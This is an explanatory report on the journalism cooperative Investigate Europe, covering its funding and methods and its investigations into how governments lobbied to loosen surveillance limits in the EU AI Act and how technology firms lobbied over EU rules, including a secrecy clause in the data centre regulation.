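# Investigate Europe's reporting on lobbying over the AI Act and EU technology rules

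## What is Investigate Europe and who pays for it?

Investigate Europe is a non-profit cooperative of journalists who investigate European subjects together and publish the results with newspapers, broadcasters and websites in their own countries. It launched in 2016, is based in Berlin, and by September 2025 had more than 20 members in 12 countries. Most of its work covers subjects other than technology, including care homes, pesticides, arms sales to Russia and the treatment of child migrants.

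Two investigations matter most for lobbying over EU technology rules, one into lobbying by governments and the other by industry. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) used confidential documents to describe how governments pressed for looser limits on police and border surveillance in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported how Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, got a secrecy clause written into a separate EU rule on data centres.

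### Origins and legal form

The founders began planning in 2015, during the eurozone debt crisis. They thought the media across Europe were covering the crisis badly, because reporters saw it from their own country's point of view and knew too little about the EU's institutions. Investigate Europe still gives this as its reason for existing.

According to Journalism Directory's *Investigate Europe*, nine journalists ran a pilot project in 2016. For their first investigation, on border control, they interviewed more than 200 people, from border guards to industrialists. Three of the nine journalists (Maria Maggiore, Leïla Miñano and Harald Schumann) wrote the AI Act investigation nine years later.

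The pilot was not a legal entity. Two established organisations, Journalismfund Europe in Belgium and n-ost in Berlin, hosted it, and the donors' money passed through them. Journalismfund Europe calls its role a "firewall". Donors signed grant agreements with the fund, which paid the journalists, covered their expenses and reported back to the donors. No donor had a contract with a reporter, but the separation was limited because every donor knew which team the money was for.

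In September 2020 the team registered its own company in Berlin as a charitable European Cooperative Society, a form EU law offers to cooperatives that operate in more than one member state. Investigate Europe says its team owns the cooperative, so it has no separate owner who could sell it or block a story. But after the team became independent, its host no longer separated donors from reporters. Grants could now go straight to the cooperative, and today mostly the organisation's own rules protect its reporting from donors.

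### Working method

A reporter at Investigate Europe who has an idea for an investigation develops it with a colleague, who also gives a second opinion, and they pitch it to the team. If the team accepts, the two become "head investigators" and write the final report, while an editorial coordinator manages the process. Sheffield (2025), in *Mastermind, moderator or manager?*, compares this with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the network behind the Panama Papers, where a central office in Washington has traditionally chosen the subject, often because someone has leaked it a large set of files.

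The core team then agrees on its research questions, and reporters in several countries work on them at the same time. They file freedom of information requests, read documents, build datasets, interview people and share their findings with each other. Simantke's *The Challenges of Coordinating a Multinational Team of Investigative Journalists* describes how this worked on the border investigation. The team kept its chat software and files on its own servers for security. It held a video call once or twice a week and met in person every eight to ten weeks, because people who share sensitive information have to trust each other. Everyone spoke good English, but the founders had underestimated how much extra work it would take to put notes into English accurately enough for colleagues to quote safely.

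Reporters then check each other's facts and look for national bias, which the founders had complained about. Each member writes for a national audience, keeping the same facts and thesis but changing the context. Simantke gave the example of readers in France and Belgium, who, soon after terrorist attacks, weighed security against data protection differently from readers in Scandinavia. Finally, the media partners publish in their own languages, and Investigate Europe publishes on its own site in English, French, German and Italian.

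The method suits stories about EU lawmaking rather well. A government can tell its voters one thing and argue for another in Brussels, and a reporter who covers only one capital sees only one of the 27 governments negotiating. One weakness is that the partners work from common findings and an agreed thesis, so ten outlets carrying a story don't amount to ten independent confirmations of it. If the core team misreads a document, partners in every country can repeat the mistake.

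Investigate Europe's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven cross-border investigations for the year, which led to 97 coordinated publications with 43 media partners. The directors call it the most productive year since the launch. One investigation covered the AI Act. The others covered aircraft parts reaching Russia despite sanctions, EU defence money that benefited an Israeli state-owned company, the sterilisation of trans people, online gambling, investment scams and old landfills.

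### The accounts

The same report gives income of €1,184,648 and spending of €1,171,880 for 2025. The income breaks down like this:

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | €498,354 | 42.1% |
| Wealthy individuals | €496,000 | 41.9% |
| Other income | €85,109 | 7.2% |
| Media partnerships | €78,211 | 6.6% |
| Small supporters | €26,974 | 2.3% |

Foundations and wealthy individuals together provided about 84% of the money, while the outlets that published the stories provided under 7%. Total spending averaged about €167,000 per investigation, and everything the outlets paid that year would have covered less than half of one.

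Investigate Europe calls itself independent. It takes no advertising money, and its partners pay too little to have much influence over it, but it depends on philanthropists. Without their money it would have had about €190,000 in 2025, enough for roughly two months at its current rate of spending. The organisation says its donors do not interfere with its editorial work, and Journalismfund Europe said the same about the early years. Both have an interest in that answer, so the disclosure rule deserves a close look.

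Investigate Europe's rule is to name every entity that gives more than €1,000 a year. It reports gifts from private individuals only as a total, unless one person's payments exceed 10% of the annual budget. For 2025 that threshold was about €118,000, so a person could have given €100,000 without having to be named.

This is a large gap, because individuals gave nearly as much as foundations did. The accounts list their €496,000 as a single figure, without naming any of them. As few as five people could have given all of it anonymously, if each gave just under the €100,000 threshold. There are decent reasons to spare private donors publicity, but a newsroom that investigates hidden influence is asking readers to trust it about the source of two fifths of its income.

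Much more is known about the foundations, partly because they publish their own grants:

- The Logan Foundation's *Investigate Europe gSCE mbH* records $120,000 over two years from 2021, $75,000 in 2023 and $175,000 over two years from 2024, all for general running costs.
- The Schöpflin Stiftung's *Investigate Europe*, an undated page by a German foundation, gives a partnership since 2018 and €80,000 a year.
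- The Rudolf Augstein Stiftung, also German, contributed €110,000 between 2016 and 2022.

Other early supporters included the Open Society Initiative for Europe, the Italian foundation Cariplo, Norway's Fritt Ord and the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, which has ties to Germany's trade unions. Journalismfund Europe also named one early private donor, Karde-Marie Wirtz.

None of these funders is a technology company. A direct corporate gift of any size would fall under the €1,000 rule, so any undisclosed technology money would come through the unnamed individuals. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the rule can't exclude it.

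### Grants for reporting on AI

Investigate Europe has one indirect connection to a technology company, through the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that pays for journalism. In October 2024 the Pulitzer Center (2024) chose Nico Schmidt, a Berlin reporter on Investigate Europe's staff, as one of nine AI Accountability Fellows. The ten-month fellowship provided money, training, and help with data and research. The programme's funders included the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, the Open Society Foundations and Luminate. The Pulitzer Center also lists the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, as a supporter of its AI reporting.

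It is hard to see much of a conflict of interest here. IBM's name is on a university lab, which is one of several funders of a programme that supported one reporter for less than a year. The fellowship would also have ended around August 2025, ten months after it was announced, while Schmidt's article on data centre secrecy, written with Ella Joyner, came out in April 2026. Schmidt has reported on AI steadily since the fellowship, though. Investigate Europe's staff profile, *Nico Schmidt*, lists 2026 stories about facial recognition in Brazilian schools and the sale to India of surveillance technology that the EU bans.

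Another grant looks more awkward because the European Commission, which adopted the secrecy clause, is one of the backers of the fund that awarded it. IJ4EU (2026), which supports cross-border investigative journalism, awarded €46,400 to Investigate Europe and partners for work on the environmental footprint of data centres. Three media-support organisations run the fund at arm's length from its donors and an outside jury picks the projects, a buffer much like the old firewall. IJ4EU kept the project details confidential, so nothing links this grant to the April 2026 article. If the grant did help pay for that article, the Commission helped fund unflattering coverage of itself, which would be evidence that the buffer works.

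### How the EU makes a law

Both investigations turn on who could influence a text, at what moment, and who was able to watch. That depends on the procedure.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It prohibits some uses, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but requires documentation, human oversight and registration in a European database. Most other systems face light obligations or none. Article 2(3) exempts AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

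Nearly every EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal is public, and so in general are the written comments that companies and campaigners submit. Officials' conversations with lobbyists during drafting are much harder to follow, and a company that wants to shape a law has good reason to lobby early, before officials have a text to defend.

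The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which each work out their own version. In Parliament, members propose amendments and vote on them, first in committee and then as a full house. Outsiders can read the amendments and watch the votes, but they can't see who suggested the wording. In the Council, the governments of the 27 member states negotiate. Ministers hold their formal votes in public, but by then officials have usually settled most of the substance in working groups and in Coreper, the closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. A government can argue for a change there without its voters hearing about it. The AI Act investigation was based on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings.

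Governments use this stage to make substantial changes to proposals. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping a registration duty for providers whose systems are not considered high-risk, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Most member states wanted to restore the duty in a simpler form. Agence Europe reported that only France explicitly favoured abolishing it.

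Once Parliament and Council have their positions, their negotiators meet with the Commission in a trilogue, which is also closed, to agree on a common text. The last trilogue on the AI Act began on 6 December 2023. An official told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators spent a day and a half in a room and reached the prohibitions at six in the morning. Parliament and the ministers must still approve the result in public, but they rarely reopen a compromise that took so long to reach.

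Companies have no seat in Coreper or in a trilogue, but they can lobby those who do, and a national government is often the most useful one to lobby. TIME reported during the AI Act trilogue that big technology companies had been trying to weaken the law throughout, and that the French, German and Italian governments were now calling for weaker rules too. France and Germany were home to Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two AI developers that opposed regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. When a government defends a national company, state lobbying becomes hard to distinguish from corporate lobbying, although only the government has a vote.

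Laws often leave details to be settled later, and can let the Commission settle them through a delegated act, which Parliament and Council may reject as a whole but can't amend. The Commission circulates a draft, invites comments and then adopts a final text. These acts tend to be technical and get little press attention, so a company with a specialist on the subject may find few people arguing against it. The data centre rule was a delegated act under a 2023 energy efficiency directive, which obliges data centre operators to report figures such as their energy and water use. According to Schmidt and Joyner, the rule went from first draft to final text between December 2023 and March 2024.

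## What did it find about governments' lobbying on the AI Act?

On 22 January 2025, Maggiore and colleagues published an account of how Europe's governments had negotiated the AI Act's prohibitions, which began to apply eleven days later. They drew on the Coreper documents, including minutes, and on interviews with people present at the negotiations. Disclose in France, Netzpolitik in Germany, Il Fatto Quotidiano in Italy and partners in four other countries also published the investigation.

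Investigate Europe's main claim was that France led the governments' campaign for looser limits on surveillance, and that the campaign succeeded. The evidence for the campaign is strong, but the evidence for its success is mixed, because the governments won some points outright and lost others. The reporters also made several mistakes about what the final law allows.

### What the minutes can show

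Coreper minutes record which ambassador asked for what and when, but they can't show that one government's request caused the final wording, because several governments often wanted the same thing. Parliament's negotiators, who were exhausted in this case, also had to agree to the result. Agence Europe reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions* that the two sides were still arguing over the prohibitions on 8 December 2023, two days after the last trilogue began.

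Some of the requests that ambassadors made in Coreper may have come from the police. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained a separate set of documents about police influence on the Act. According to its *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, a body of national police officials called the European Clearing Board worked extensively to weaken the safeguards, and police forces claimed credit for many of the exemptions.

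In December 2023, Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, published by Netzpolitik, made public a leaked text that the Council had put forward during the last trilogue. The governments' joint demands were therefore public 13 months before Investigate Europe's story, which added the names, the dates and some of the ambassadors' own words. Comparing the leaked text with the final Act gives a rough measure of how much the governments got.

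### The national security exemption

On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Eight other governments backed the French position at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

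France was defending an exemption that was already in the Council's position. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* that France introduced it while holding the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022. The Council's common position of December 2022 then kept national security, defence and military uses outside the law, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

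Events a year later are less clear. In the trilogue text that Henning published, the Council proposed an outright exclusion only for systems with "exclusively" military or defence purposes, and mentioned national security separately, as a competence of the member states. The final Article 2(3), available in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, extends the outright exclusion to national security. Somebody restored that wording at a very late stage. France is the obvious candidate, but minutes from 2022 can't show whether it was responsible.

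Maggiore and colleagues wrote that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations or political protests with AI surveillance. This claim seems too broad. Thirteen days after their article, the European Commission gave its own reading in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Under this reading, whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, whoever operates it. Police work, including protection against threats to public security, counts as law enforcement, so the Act covers it. The Act also covers a system that a company sells for both police work and national security. But an intelligence agency, or a private firm working for one, could use live facial recognition to gather intelligence without the Act applying. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

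The reporters were right that the exemption covers private companies. Article 2(3) also excludes systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. A lawyer in Parliament's conservative EPP group told the reporters that France could ask China to take satellite pictures and sell France the data. The example is far-fetched, but the article's wording gives it some basis.

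### Live facial recognition and the list of crimes

Maggiore and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that the Act "broadly" prohibits the use of AI in public spaces. Article 5, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains a much narrower ban, on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement. This means recognising people at a distance, as cameras film them, from their faces or other bodily features. The ban doesn't cover software that counts a crowd, for example. The reporters made the exceptions look larger than they are by starting from a general ban that never existed.

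Police may still use real-time identification for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and ask within 24 hours.

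Governments fought over the list of crimes, among other things. In late November 2023 the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary all pushed for a wider scope, and several states wanted dozens more offences. Instead, the list shrank from 19 offences in the Council's trilogue text to 16 in the final version, the European Commission's *Annex II*, which left out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The Council had also wanted to give police 48 hours to request approval in an emergency, but they got 24. "Environmental crime" stayed on the list, but the annex doesn't define it, and the reporters were right to point out how vague it is.

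At the same meeting, Greece separately demanded an "explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban. heise online's *AI Regulation* had reported that the Council's earlier position already left both out of its definition of public spaces.

### Emotions, beliefs and predicted crimes

The governments' clearest win was on emotion recognition, software that infers people's feelings from their faces, voices or movements. Parliament wanted a near-complete ban. On 29 November 2023 Denmark's ambassador said that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position and were "generally critical" of extending the prohibitions to law enforcement. The Council then proposed a ban limited to workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Act contains this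 almost word for word. Police and border authorities can therefore use these systems on the public without breaching this ban, although the systems count as high-risk.

The reporters were also wrong to say that under this ban companies could no longer track customers in shops to analyse what they intended to buy. The European Commission reads the ban as protecting shop workers, not customers. A supermarket can't use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, but a call centre may use software to detect that a caller is angry. The reporters said it was unclear whether employers could use such systems on job applicants, but on the Commission's reading they can't.

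One document in the investigation is a letter the French government sent to the Council on 24 November 2023 about software that sorts people by race, religion, political opinion or similar traits. France wrote that it was "very important to preserve the possibility" of searching for a person who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge. It limited this to people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk.

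About two weeks later, the Council proposed allowing such sorting where the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. This is the closest the record comes to linking one government's request to a joint position. But the condition isn't in the final Act. Article 5 bans systems that infer these traits from an individual's biometric data, but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

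It is hard to say how much that last phrase allows. Maggiore and colleagues took it to mean that police were free to use the systems on anyone. The Commission summarises the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data, by police or others. The French example may not fall under the ban, since the Act defines biometric data by people's physical or behavioural characteristics, which do not include badges.

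The governments got less on predictive policing (the use of algorithms to forecast who will commit a crime) than the investigation suggests. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool" in October 2023. At the time, Spain held the Council presidency and already used such algorithms. A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. According to Maggiore and colleagues, the final text allows the systems as long as a human oversees them.

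The Act bans any system that predicts a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The Council's trilogue text was much weaker. It would only have stopped police from opening an investigation into someone based on a prediction alone, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human check. Parliament seems to have won much of this argument, though the word "solely" leaves room for systems that combine profiling with other information.

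### Companies that classify their own systems

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a company decide that its system isn't high-risk even if it belongs to a category the Act lists as high-risk. Maggiore and colleagues obtained a working document in which Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies".

The criticism is fair, but the investigation left out the clause's limits. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system must pose no significant risk and perform only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for a human assessment. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The company must also document its assessment, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The clause may be of little use for police tools. For example, the Commission says that software estimating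 how much danger a domestic violence victim is in can't escape the high-risk rules, because it involves profiling.

It is also unclear which government wanted the clause, because Maggiore and colleagues don't name a state that asked for self-assessment. They quote a French warning of 15 November 2023 that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role", but France was arguing for wider permission to use the technologies, not for self-assessment. The Council of the EU (2023) recorded that Coreper had given the presidency a revised mandate on high-risk classification on 29 September, so the ambassadors did deal with the subject.

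### Do other laws fill the gap?

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the reporters that the exemptions would have little effect in practice. He is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, but said that an exception in the Act does not make something legal, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

Ekker is right on the legal point, and the investigation's opening claim that governments would "have the power" to use these technologies within days is wrong. The Act's prohibitions didn't apply to anyone before 2 February 2025, so an exemption from them couldn't give police a new power. For real-time identification, Article 5(5) also requires a national law that authorises it and sets detailed rules. Statewatch's *Annex I* likewise lists high-risk police systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law.

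The exemptions still matter, because an EU-wide ban would bind every government whatever its national law allowed, while an exemption leaves protection to each country's parliament and courts. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubted that this would help the people affected. Van Brakel said that oversight mostly starts after the violation, and that public authorities often use AI on vulnerable people who are in no position to complain.

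A Spanish case supports both of them. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. When the campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on grounds of national security. Spain's Supreme Court did not reject that argument until 2025. The dispute began before the Act, but it shows how far a government may stretch the term "national security" and how long a court may take to correct it.

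Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks EU law limits the exemption. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Vogiatzoglou cites La Quadrature du Net (2020), in which the Court of Justice held that the security exception covers purely governmental activity, but that EU law applies where a state makes private companies take part. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, so the Court could interpret it narrowly. Data protection law would still apply to a security service's AI system if, for instance, the personal data had come from an internet provider.

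This is probably the best argument against the investigation's bleaker predictions, but it depends on somebody bringing a case. Prabu and Wisniak also ask whether rulings about telecommunications data extend to AI. The line between national and public security is blurred too. Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court treats a national security threat as serious and present or foreseeable, and a public security threat as more general and permanent, a distinction a company can hardly apply when it designs a product. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the prohibitions took effect.

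### France's defence

The French government didn't answer the reporters' questions before publication, but a minister soon had to respond in the National Assembly. The Assembly's official record, *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*, is dated 29 January 2025. Ugo Bernalicis, a member of the left-wing party La France insoumise, cited Disclose's version of the story and accused the government of secretly scheming for real-time facial recognition. He quoted the letter about religious and political symbols but left out its condition about extremism and terrorism.

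Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, acknowledged that France had asked for exemptions. He said it does so systematically when the Commission moves into areas that belong to member states, such as national security. He also argued that some of the Act's provisions would have left France and Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools for years.

The argument about national security has a basis in the EU treaties, although the Court has held that a state can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. The argument about dependence is harder to follow as a defence of surveillance exemptions. A ban on using live facial recognition applies to American and Chinese software as much as to French software, so it wouldn't push French police towards foreign suppliers. The argument makes more sense as an objection to the Act's rules for AI developers, which France also opposed.

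Bernalicis replied that the government had banned certain uses as an unacceptable risk and was now prepared to allow them for the state. Barrot called out "No!", and Bernalicis's speaking time ran out.

### Sales to Brazil and India

Investigate Europe also reported on the Act's limited reach outside the EU. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) reported that more than 1,700 schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná take attendance using facial recognition from Innovatrics, a Slovak company. A teacher photographs the class, and the software marks any pupil it doesn't find as absent. Researchers who tested it in one school measured 91.1% accuracy, below the 95% required by the contract. Attendance affects whether poor families qualify for Bolsa Família, Brazil's main welfare payment, although the reporters found no confirmed case of a family losing money because of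 an error.

The AI Act doesn't ban this use in Europe either, but data protection law has been the obstacle. Sweden's regulator fined a school board in 2019 for trying a similar system on 22 pupils, and a court in Marseille stopped two school projects in 2020.

The Indian case is closer to the AI Act's prohibitions. *Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, July 2026) traced software from Herta Security, a Barcelona company, to railway stations across eastern India. The railway had announced 540 facial recognition systems at 143 stations, and a business partner of Herta said the watchlist held around one million people. Four legal scholars told the reporters that this deployment, and another across Ahmedabad, would be unlawful in the EU. Herta said it couldn't control how authorities used its products. It has received more than €3.3 million in EU research funding since 2020.

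The subtitle of the Indian story refers to surveillance technology "banned in EU", which is slightly imprecise. The Act bans police from using such software in certain ways, but Herta can still sell it in Europe. The story does support Ekker's point about national law. Seventeen months after Investigate Europe warned that governments were about to gain the power to use real-time identification, Spain had still passed no law authorising it, so its own police couldn't legally have run the Indian railway system.

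The Act doesn't cover these sales because it defines "placing on the market" as supplying a system on the EU market. It can apply to a company outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, but not to an Indian police force that stops an Indian traveller. Parliament had wanted to prohibit the export of banned systems. During the last trilogue, campaigners writing in EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) accused the member states of resisting this. The final law has no such ban. The EU has separate export rules for surveillance technology, updated in 2021. According to The Record's *European countries are exporting surveillance tech*, Human Rights Watch found that European companies sold spyware and similar tools to governments with records of abuse, and accused the Commission of failing to enforce the rules.

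## What has it shown about technology companies' lobbying in Brussels?

Investigate Europe's findings about technology companies concern the EU's response to disinformation in 2018 and the 2024 rule on data centres. It does not appear to have published any investigation of how companies lobbied over the AI Act. Its list of articles by Nico Schmidt, who covers AI, runs to July 2026 and contains none.

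Most of the detailed public record of corporate lobbying on the AI Act comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory also contributed to the data centre story.

### The campaign groups on the AI Act

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) counted 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had reported by mid-January 2023. Business interests accounted for 565 of them, or 56%, with 391 held with companies and 174 with trade associations. Google had the most, with 28. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14.

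The true number was probably higher, because most members reported their meetings voluntarily and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, didn't have to report any. But Schyns counted every meeting whose description mentioned AI, so some of the 565 may not have been about the AI Act, although a summary carried by PYMNTS presented them all that way. For 2023 alone, Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share of meetings on the Act at 66% for members of Parliament and 86% for senior Commission officials.

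These figures measure access, which didn't get the companies everything they wanted. In 2022 Google and Microsoft argued against rules for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Microsoft saw "no need" for a specific section on these systems, but the final Act has one.

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave the companies another chance to lobby. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports the two groups' findings on how thirteen experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025. About 1,000 participants could comment. Companies that develop large models had their own workshops with the chairs, while most others could do little in workshops beyond voting on questions with emojis. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, nearly half the organisations invited to the developers' workshops were American companies.

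A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring". Developers know things about their models that the drafters needed to know, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act hadn't obliged the Commission to include civil society. But campaigners could hardly answer arguments made in workshops they didn't attend.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with industry's lobbying papers in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*. In the closest match, Dot Europe, which represents internet companies, asked the Commission to stop making companies register systems that they had themselves decided weren't high-risk, and the Commission proposed exactly that. The trade associations DigitalEurope and CCIA wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after technical standards were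 ready. The Commission proposed a delay of almost a year and a half.

This is decent evidence that the Commission and the industry wanted the same things, but weaker evidence that one persuaded the other, since the groups chose which passages to compare and other industries were lobbying too. The groups themselves thought insurers had been the most influential lobbyists on automated decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan.

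### The expert group on disinformation

In January 2018 the Commission brought together 39 experts to recommend a response to online disinformation. They included researchers, media executives, campaigners, and employees of Facebook and Google. Their report led to a voluntary code of practice for the platforms.

Schmidt and Dupont-Nivet (2019) reported that, according to members of an EU expert group, Facebook and Google had pressed the group to soften its recommendations on fake news. openDemocracy published the story, *Facebook and Google pressured EU experts to soften fake news regulations*, in May 2019, a few days before the European elections.

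The dispute was about competition policy. Monique Goyens, the head of BEUC, and some other members wanted the group to consider whether competition law could help limit disinformation. That could have led the EU's competition commissioner to examine whether the platforms' business models helped false stories spread. Goyens said that Richard Allan, Facebook's chief lobbyist and a fellow member, warned during a break that Facebook would be "controversial" if the group pursued the idea.

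An anonymous member alleged that Allan threatened to end Facebook's support for journalistic and academic projects unless the group dropped the subject. The group never held its proposed vote on competition tools. Its 44-page report mentioned a possible link between business models and disinformation only in a footnote.

The complaint about Google was that it had allies among the group's members. At least ten organisations represented in the group had received money from the company. One was the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which had declared its funding when it applied. Goyens said some other members' conflicts of interest had not been made clear to everyone.

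Google declined to comment. Facebook at first declined too, then called the story "a deliberate misrepresentation of a technical discussion". Its statement didn't address whether Allan had mentioned funding. Another member, Alexios Mantzarlis, thought the talk of backroom pressure was exaggerated. CJR's *New report says tech platforms ‘blackmailed’ EU policy experts* (2019) reports that he compared the group to a political comedy rather than a political thriller, and said that media companies had lobbied as well.

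Neither witness was neutral. Goyens runs an organisation that lobbies for consumers, and Mantzarlis had run a fact-checking network that received money from Google. The platforms probably did apply pressure, since several members described it. The only source for the threat to funding is one unnamed person.

### How the confidentiality clause entered the data centre rule

The data centre investigation of April 2026 has much firmer evidence, because it relies on texts that anyone can compare.

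The energy efficiency directive behind the rule required member states to make operators publish their figures, except where the law protects trade secrets. It also set up a European database, open to the public only in aggregated form. In its December 2023 draft rule, the Commission planned to publish the figures as totals for each country and for the EU.

On 15 January 2024 DigitalEurope proposed adding a paragraph to Article 5 and a recital, one of the introductory passages in which EU lawmakers give their reasons. The proposals are in DigitalEurope's *Response to the public consultation on a reporting scheme for data centres* (2024). Microsoft submitted an identical article, according to Schmidt and Joyner. The Commission adopted its final text on 14 March, and the match with European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) is very close:

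| | DigitalEurope's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the secret | "The European database, Commission and Member States concerned" | "The Commission and Member States concerned" |
| What they must keep secret | "all information and key performance indicators communicated to the database" | "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" |
| Grounds | "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners" | The same words |
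| Exceptions cited in access laws | Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001 and Article 4(2)(d) of Directive 2003/4 | The same two |
| Conclusion of the recital | "it is necessary to introduce measures to ensure" confidentiality | "it is necessary to ensure" confidentiality |

The Commission did make some changes. It corrected the directive number, which DigitalEurope had mistyped, and rejected a proposal to erase the figures within two years. It also kept at least one requirement that DigitalEurope wanted removed, to report the floor area of computer rooms.

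The rule is a delegated act, as its title and legal basis show, although *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), the version for the media partner Tech Policy Press, calls it an implementing regulation. The difference affects who shares responsibility for the rule, because Parliament and the Council could have vetoed it and didn't.

### What the clause adds to aggregation

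The Commission publishes only aggregated figures on its own initiative, but a journalist or a resident can still request the figures for one data centre under freedom of information law. Normally the authority would have to weigh the company's commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure. The clause classifies every figure as commercially sensitive in advance, which gives officials a ready reason to refuse.

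DigitalEurope was open about this purpose. It worried that the database could expose the figures to "access requests from competitors and NGOs". It argued that competitors could work out what hardware a company used from details such as its number of server racks, and that data on energy use and traffic could help attackers choose targets. These concerns are reasonable for some of the figures, but they hardly justify keeping a site's annual water consumption secret.

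Officials have already used the clause. The Guardian's version of the story, republished in the Irish Examiner as *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, quotes an email from a senior Commission official to national authorities. The official reminded them of their duty of confidentiality and wrote that all requests for the data had been "so far refused".

Schmidt and Joyner wrote that the public could no longer get the figures for individual centres. That is largely true in practice, but the clause binds only the Commission and the member states. Operators still have a separate duty to publish figures once their country has put the directive into national law. The main version of the investigation doesn't mention this duty, but Schmidt and Joyner explain it in the version for the Irish media partner The Journal. They also report there that Ireland had missed the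 first two deadlines because it still hadn't passed the law.

The EU clause may also weaken that second route. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have cited "harmonization" with EU rules while lobbying Germany to treat figures on individual centres as business secrets.

### Does matching text prove influence?

The match is very hard to explain by coincidence. The draft had no such clause, the lobbyists supplied one, and two months later the Commission adopted nearly the same sentences with the same two legal references.

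The Commission also copied a weakness in DigitalEurope's argument. In their recitals, both reason that because trade secrets must stay confidential, all the reported figures must too. That doesn't follow, because many of the figures may not be trade secrets.

The Commission told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The claim has some support, since the directive already protected trade secrets and a draft study of June 2023 had marked figures on data storage, processing and traffic as non-public. But these protections covered only some of the figures. DigitalEurope itself complained that the draft gave no guidance on which data were confidential and left them open to access requests. It would have had little reason to propose the clause if the draft already protected the same data.

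An EU official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission had received many comments on the subject and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice", which comes close to confirming the story. But AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting" on the day of publication. Her denial is literally true, since a few words differ, but it doesn't explain where the rest of the wording came from.

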